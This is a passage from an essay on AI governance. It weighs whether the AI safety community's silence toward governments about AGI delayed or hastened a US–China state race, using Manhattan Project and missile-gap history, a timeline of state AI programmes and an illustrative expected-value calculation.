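The curve is not based on data, and Futerman admits that "awakeness" is a confused concept because it combines many things. Two ministers can be equally convinced that superintelligence is coming, while one fears China and the other fears the superintelligence itself. Which they fear depends partly on who briefs them and what that person says, so a warning's content could matter more than how much it wakes anyone up.

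Governments also can't stay barely aware of AGI for long while companies keep announcing that they are building it. If every major government has to go through a stage when it might race because it hasn't yet worked out that the AI is the problem, the silence could only change when that stage began. A government that entered it in 2018 would have had more years to work this out before the systems became dangerous, but also more years to race.

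### Two sprints against nobody

Haydn Belfield published the best historical evidence for the fear in 2022, some months before he told Campos that governments would get involved whatever anyone did. Drawing mainly on books by Richard Rhodes and Daniel Ellsberg, he described two occasions when sincere experts persuaded the American government to race against a rival that wasn't racing.

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939, afraid that Germany would build a bomb, he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt. Roosevelt approved a serious programme in October 1941, and at its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme. Its leaders thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the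 materials and workers elsewhere. Belfield thinks the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade.

They also found it hard to stop. When Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter, he resigned, but no other scientist on the project did.

The second sprint followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. A month later the Gaither Report, written by a panel of experts for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles, perhaps as early as 1959. Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and didn't join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it. In 1961, when the Americans had about 40 such missiles, a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviets had four. Belfield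 thinks the false alarm brought the build-up forward by around five years. He asked readers in effective altruism whether the mood at RAND sounded familiar.

These people were among the cleverest of their generation and meant well. Ellsberg and Einstein each called his part in it the greatest mistake of his life.

### How far the comparison goes

Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb had less effect than its reputation suggests. It led to a committee and $6,000 for research. Work on the bomb sped up two years later, after a British committee concluded that scientists could build one in time to affect the war. Early warnings about AGI also led to committees, but nobody in 2017 could have written a comparable report showing that AGI could be built and roughly when.

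The missile gap is a poor guide to what a briefing about extinction would do. Everyone knew from Sputnik that rockets worked, but the experts misjudged the rival. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists four assumptions behind the case for racing, including that someone else is already racing or probably will. But an advocate can explain why AGI might kill everyone without claiming anything about what China is doing. So Belfield's second case counts heavily against Altman's story of a Chinese Manhattan Project, but much less against the warnings that the safety community held back.

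A nuclear bomb is mainly dangerous to other people, whereas AGI might kill the people who build it. Belfield's own account contains a hint that this matters even to a reckless government. He wrote that Germany gave up on the bomb partly because the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't guarantee that fission wouldn't set the atmosphere on fire. The Americans studied the same danger, decided it was negligible and carried on.

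Belfield was also looking for mistaken races, so his cases can't show how often warnings cause them. He acknowledged errors in the other direction, such as the American belief that the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb. (They needed four years, with a great deal of help from spies.)

Silence can attract attention too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The AI safety community ran little risk of this because it kept publishing books and blog posts about AGI, even though it didn't take them to governments.

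### What set off the state programmes

If warnings about AGI tend to start races, there should be some sign of it in the records of state programmes. The main programmes in China and the United States began for other reasons.

| Date | Programme or commitment | Size | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's New Generation AI Development Plan | Aims for a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | AlphaGo, American reports of 2016, the search for growth |
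| February 2019 | Trump's American AI Initiative | No new money | China's plan and other national strategies |
| 2021–2024 | Pentagon requests for AI | From about $800 million to $1.8 billion a year | Rivalry with China, pressure from contractors |
| October 2022 | American controls on chip exports | Restrictions, not spending | China's military, and fear of losing the lead in AI |
| After October 2022 | China's faster drive to make its own chips | A whole supply chain | The American controls |
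| January 2025 | Stargate data centres | $500 billion, from companies | OpenAI's need for computing power |
| August 2025 | China's AI+ plan | Targets for adoption | Productivity and an ageing population |
| November 2025 | American Genesis Mission | Over $5 billion by July 2026 | The promise of AI for science, and competition |
| March 2026 | China's 15th Five-Year Plan | One cautious line on general AI | Economic planning |

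The first big government AI programme, China's, owed a lot to the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol, and in May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie. *China and the US are battling* (2017), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, describes this as a second Sputnik, this time alarming China. Kai-Fu Lee, a technology investor in Beijing, also says the match with Ke set off China's rush to catch up. China's State Council released its plan two months after that match.

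The American government had also helped prompt China's plan. Elsa Kania, one of the plan's translators, told The New York Times in early 2018 that the American plans of 2016 were "seemingly the impetus" for it (reprinted in Business Standard as *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent*). The plan's text is consistent with this. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the State Council describes AI as "a new focus of international competition" and notes that the major developed countries are making it a national strategy. The State Council also hopes AI will bring growth, better public services and help with an ageing population.

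The best evidence in the record for an attention hazard is that China had a plan to lead the world in AI within nine months of the Obama White House publishing some measured reports on the subject. Still, *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) lists several earlier Chinese policies, including a science plan of July 2016 that made AI a key element. Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily before the government set any targets, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. Beijing became interested in AI in general, so safety researchers' silence about superintelligence did nothing to prevent that interest.

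From then on each government mostly reacted to the other. By that December, CNAS's *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017) was urging America to match the Chinese effort. Schmidt's commission and then the chip controls followed. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but had shocked Beijing into something like a Manhattan Project for semiconductors.

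The safety community does appear once in this chain, and not as a bystander. The government justified the controls by pointing to China's weapons and surveillance, but Transformer, relying on reporting by *Wired*, traces the key work to several officials who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny. So at least one person from the Future of Humanity Institute was helping to shape competition with China before ChatGPT came out, and the result sped up a Chinese state programme, though one for chips. (Transformer gets most of its money from the foundation that used to be Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET, so it had little incentive to play up this connection.)

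The American government may already have been thinking about AGI by then. A news article excerpted in Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* reports that in 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, ran a planning exercise on an AI arms race with China, possibly including the arrival of AGI. The excerpt gives little detail and omits the month. If the report is right, by the end of that year silence could do little more to keep the government from thinking about AGI.

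### After everyone knew

Officials have heard about AGI from all sides since 2023, so the years since then are a rough test of the fear that telling governments about it would start a race between states. If that fear was right, a race should have begun by now.

Evidence of a race between states is hard to find. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) wrote in October that it was "far from clear" that the United States and China were racing. They saw nothing like the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They also noted that Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, even letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. The publication Transformer found no concerted move by the Chinese state to pool computing power, which a national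 AGI project would need. The 2024 proposal for an American Manhattan Project to reach AGI hasn't led to such a project.

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing in name to a Manhattan Project for AI. Trump's order compared the two in urgency and ambition, but the mission applies AI to science. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reported that agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives 297 projects for the first year. Some of the money may not be new. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, covered reports that the mission's head was diverting existing research funds to it, which the head disputed.

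Companies spend on another scale. Chan testified that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than a hundred times what agencies had committed to Genesis by July. Belfield had calculated in 2022 that a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $84 billion a year, so four companies were planning to spend almost eight times that. Even the $500 billion for Stargate, which *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes as a grand geopolitical project, was for technology companies to find, with the president's endorsement. The Chinese state has created an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, according to a RAND study cited in Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, while Alibaba alone plans to invest over $53 billion in three years. (The Chinese figure leaves out a $138 billion venture fund that also backs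 AI-driven robots, among other things.)

These sums suggest that the fear was exaggerated, but they don't disprove it. A government has no need to build AGI when its companies are spending $650 billion. In 2018 they weren't, and a government convinced that AGI mattered might have felt it had to pay for the work itself. Governments can also speed up a race without spending much, by waiving rules, approving power stations and discouraging states from regulating, and the Trump administration has done a good deal of that. But the years since 2023 do show that officials can hear a great deal about AGI, including that it is a prize, without starting a crash programme of their own.

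A state race could still come. Rendall and colleagues think China may feel forced into one if Americans keep insisting that it has begun.

### Everyone except governments

Although people in AI safety avoided defence ministries, they talked freely about AGI to programmers, entrepreneurs and investors, some of whom decided to build it.

DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first big investor, through a conference that MIRI ran under its earlier name. Altman had praised Bostrom's book months before he helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, over four times the estimated spending of all AI safety organisations the year before. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, led the second. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter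 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He may have been teasing, but he supported the claim by saying that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find money and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Silence toward governments did not slow the race between companies, which some of the people worried about AGI helped to start. The release of ChatGPT by one of those companies then ended the silence. The race between companies may also have prompted the first state programme. If talk among technologists helped to fund DeepMind, and DeepMind's program was Beijing's Sputnik moment, then the community contributed to China's 2017 plan without speaking to any government.

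Somebody would probably have built something like ChatGPT without the safety community, though perhaps some years later. Google had its own AI laboratory by 2011, and its researchers didn't need Yudkowsky to invent the transformer, the 2017 design behind GPT-3 and nearly every large language model since.

Keeping silent only towards governments could also have been worth something. States have armies, spies and far more money than a start-up had in 2017, so a race among a few laboratories was less dangerous than one that included two superpowers. Someone who had failed to prevent the first could sensibly try to prevent the second. But the companies were always going to show governments what AI could do, and the money and recruits that the community sent them made this happen sooner, which shortened the period in which silence towards governments could achieve anything.

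### What a month of delay has to be worth

A simple calculation helps to show what the disagreement turns on. The numbers in it are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them.

Suppose the restraint had a 20% chance of delaying a race between states by 12 months and a 50% chance of delaying governments' readiness for AGI by six months. The expected delay was then 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 months for the race and 0.5 × 6 = 3 months for readiness. Since 3 / 2.4 = 1.25, the restraint did more good than harm only if delaying the race by a month was worth more than having governments ready 1.25 months sooner.

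| What changes | Expected delay (months) | Expected loss of readiness (months) | Months of readiness a month of delay must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Chance of delay falls to 2% | 0.24 | 3 | 12.5 |
| Chance of delay rises to 50% | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Delay lasts 3 months | 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| Delay lasts 36 months | 7.2 | 3 | 0.42 |
| Chance of lost readiness falls to 25% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
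| Chance of lost readiness rises to 75% | 2.4 | 4.5 | 1.88 |
| Governments lose 3 months of readiness | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| Governments lose 12 months of readiness | 2.4 | 6 | 2.5 |

Doubling any input shifts the break-even point by a factor of two, so the answer depends most on the input with the widest range of reasonable estimates, which is the chance that the silence delayed anything. Someone thinking of Szilárd might say 50%, and someone who remembers how little the governors did after Musk's warning in 2017 might say 2%. That range moves the break-even point 25-fold. The range for the length of the delay moves it 12-fold, and the ranges for the two readiness inputs move it three- or fourfold.

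The chance that warning governments earlier would have started a race was probably well below 20%, since no official known to have heard about AGI, before or after ChatGPT, started a crash programme to build it. If the chance was 5%, silence was the better choice only if a month of delay was worth at least five months of readiness.

Delaying a race between states could matter a great deal to someone who fears the race itself more than an early AGI. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of racing: a rival may overtake you, the contest may turn into a war, and everyone may cut corners on safety until they lose control of the AI. If a race would make nuclear war noticeably more likely, a month without one is very valuable. Delaying a race is less valuable as a way to gain time before AGI, because work continues at the normal speed in the meantime. If a race doubles the pace of progress,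 putting it off by 12 months postpones AGI by only six. If it makes progress 25% faster, the same delay postpones AGI by less than two and a half months.

Other people in the field would put the value lower still. Some think that government control of AGI might reduce the danger, since a few guarded projects offer fewer chances of an accident than many private ones. The silence may also have hastened a race by letting companies and hawks be the first to describe AGI to governments. A 10% chance that it brought a race forward by 12 months would cancel half of the expected delay of 2.4 months.

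The benefit of silence also depends on nobody else telling the government. If there was an even chance that officials would learn about AGI's power from a company or a rival, the benefit falls from 2.4 months to 1.2 and the break-even point doubles to 2.5. If the chance was 95%, as it may have been soon after ChatGPT came out, the benefit falls to 0.12 months and the break-even point rises to 25. The harm from silence doesn't shrink in the same way, because a government that has just learned of AGI's power still needs engineers, draft laws and somebody to explain the danger.

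Silence in the early years therefore had the best chance of delaying a race. Someone who kept quiet at the start of 2017 might have preserved almost six years without one before ChatGPT made the subject impossible to avoid, but by January 2022 there were at most 11 months left to preserve.
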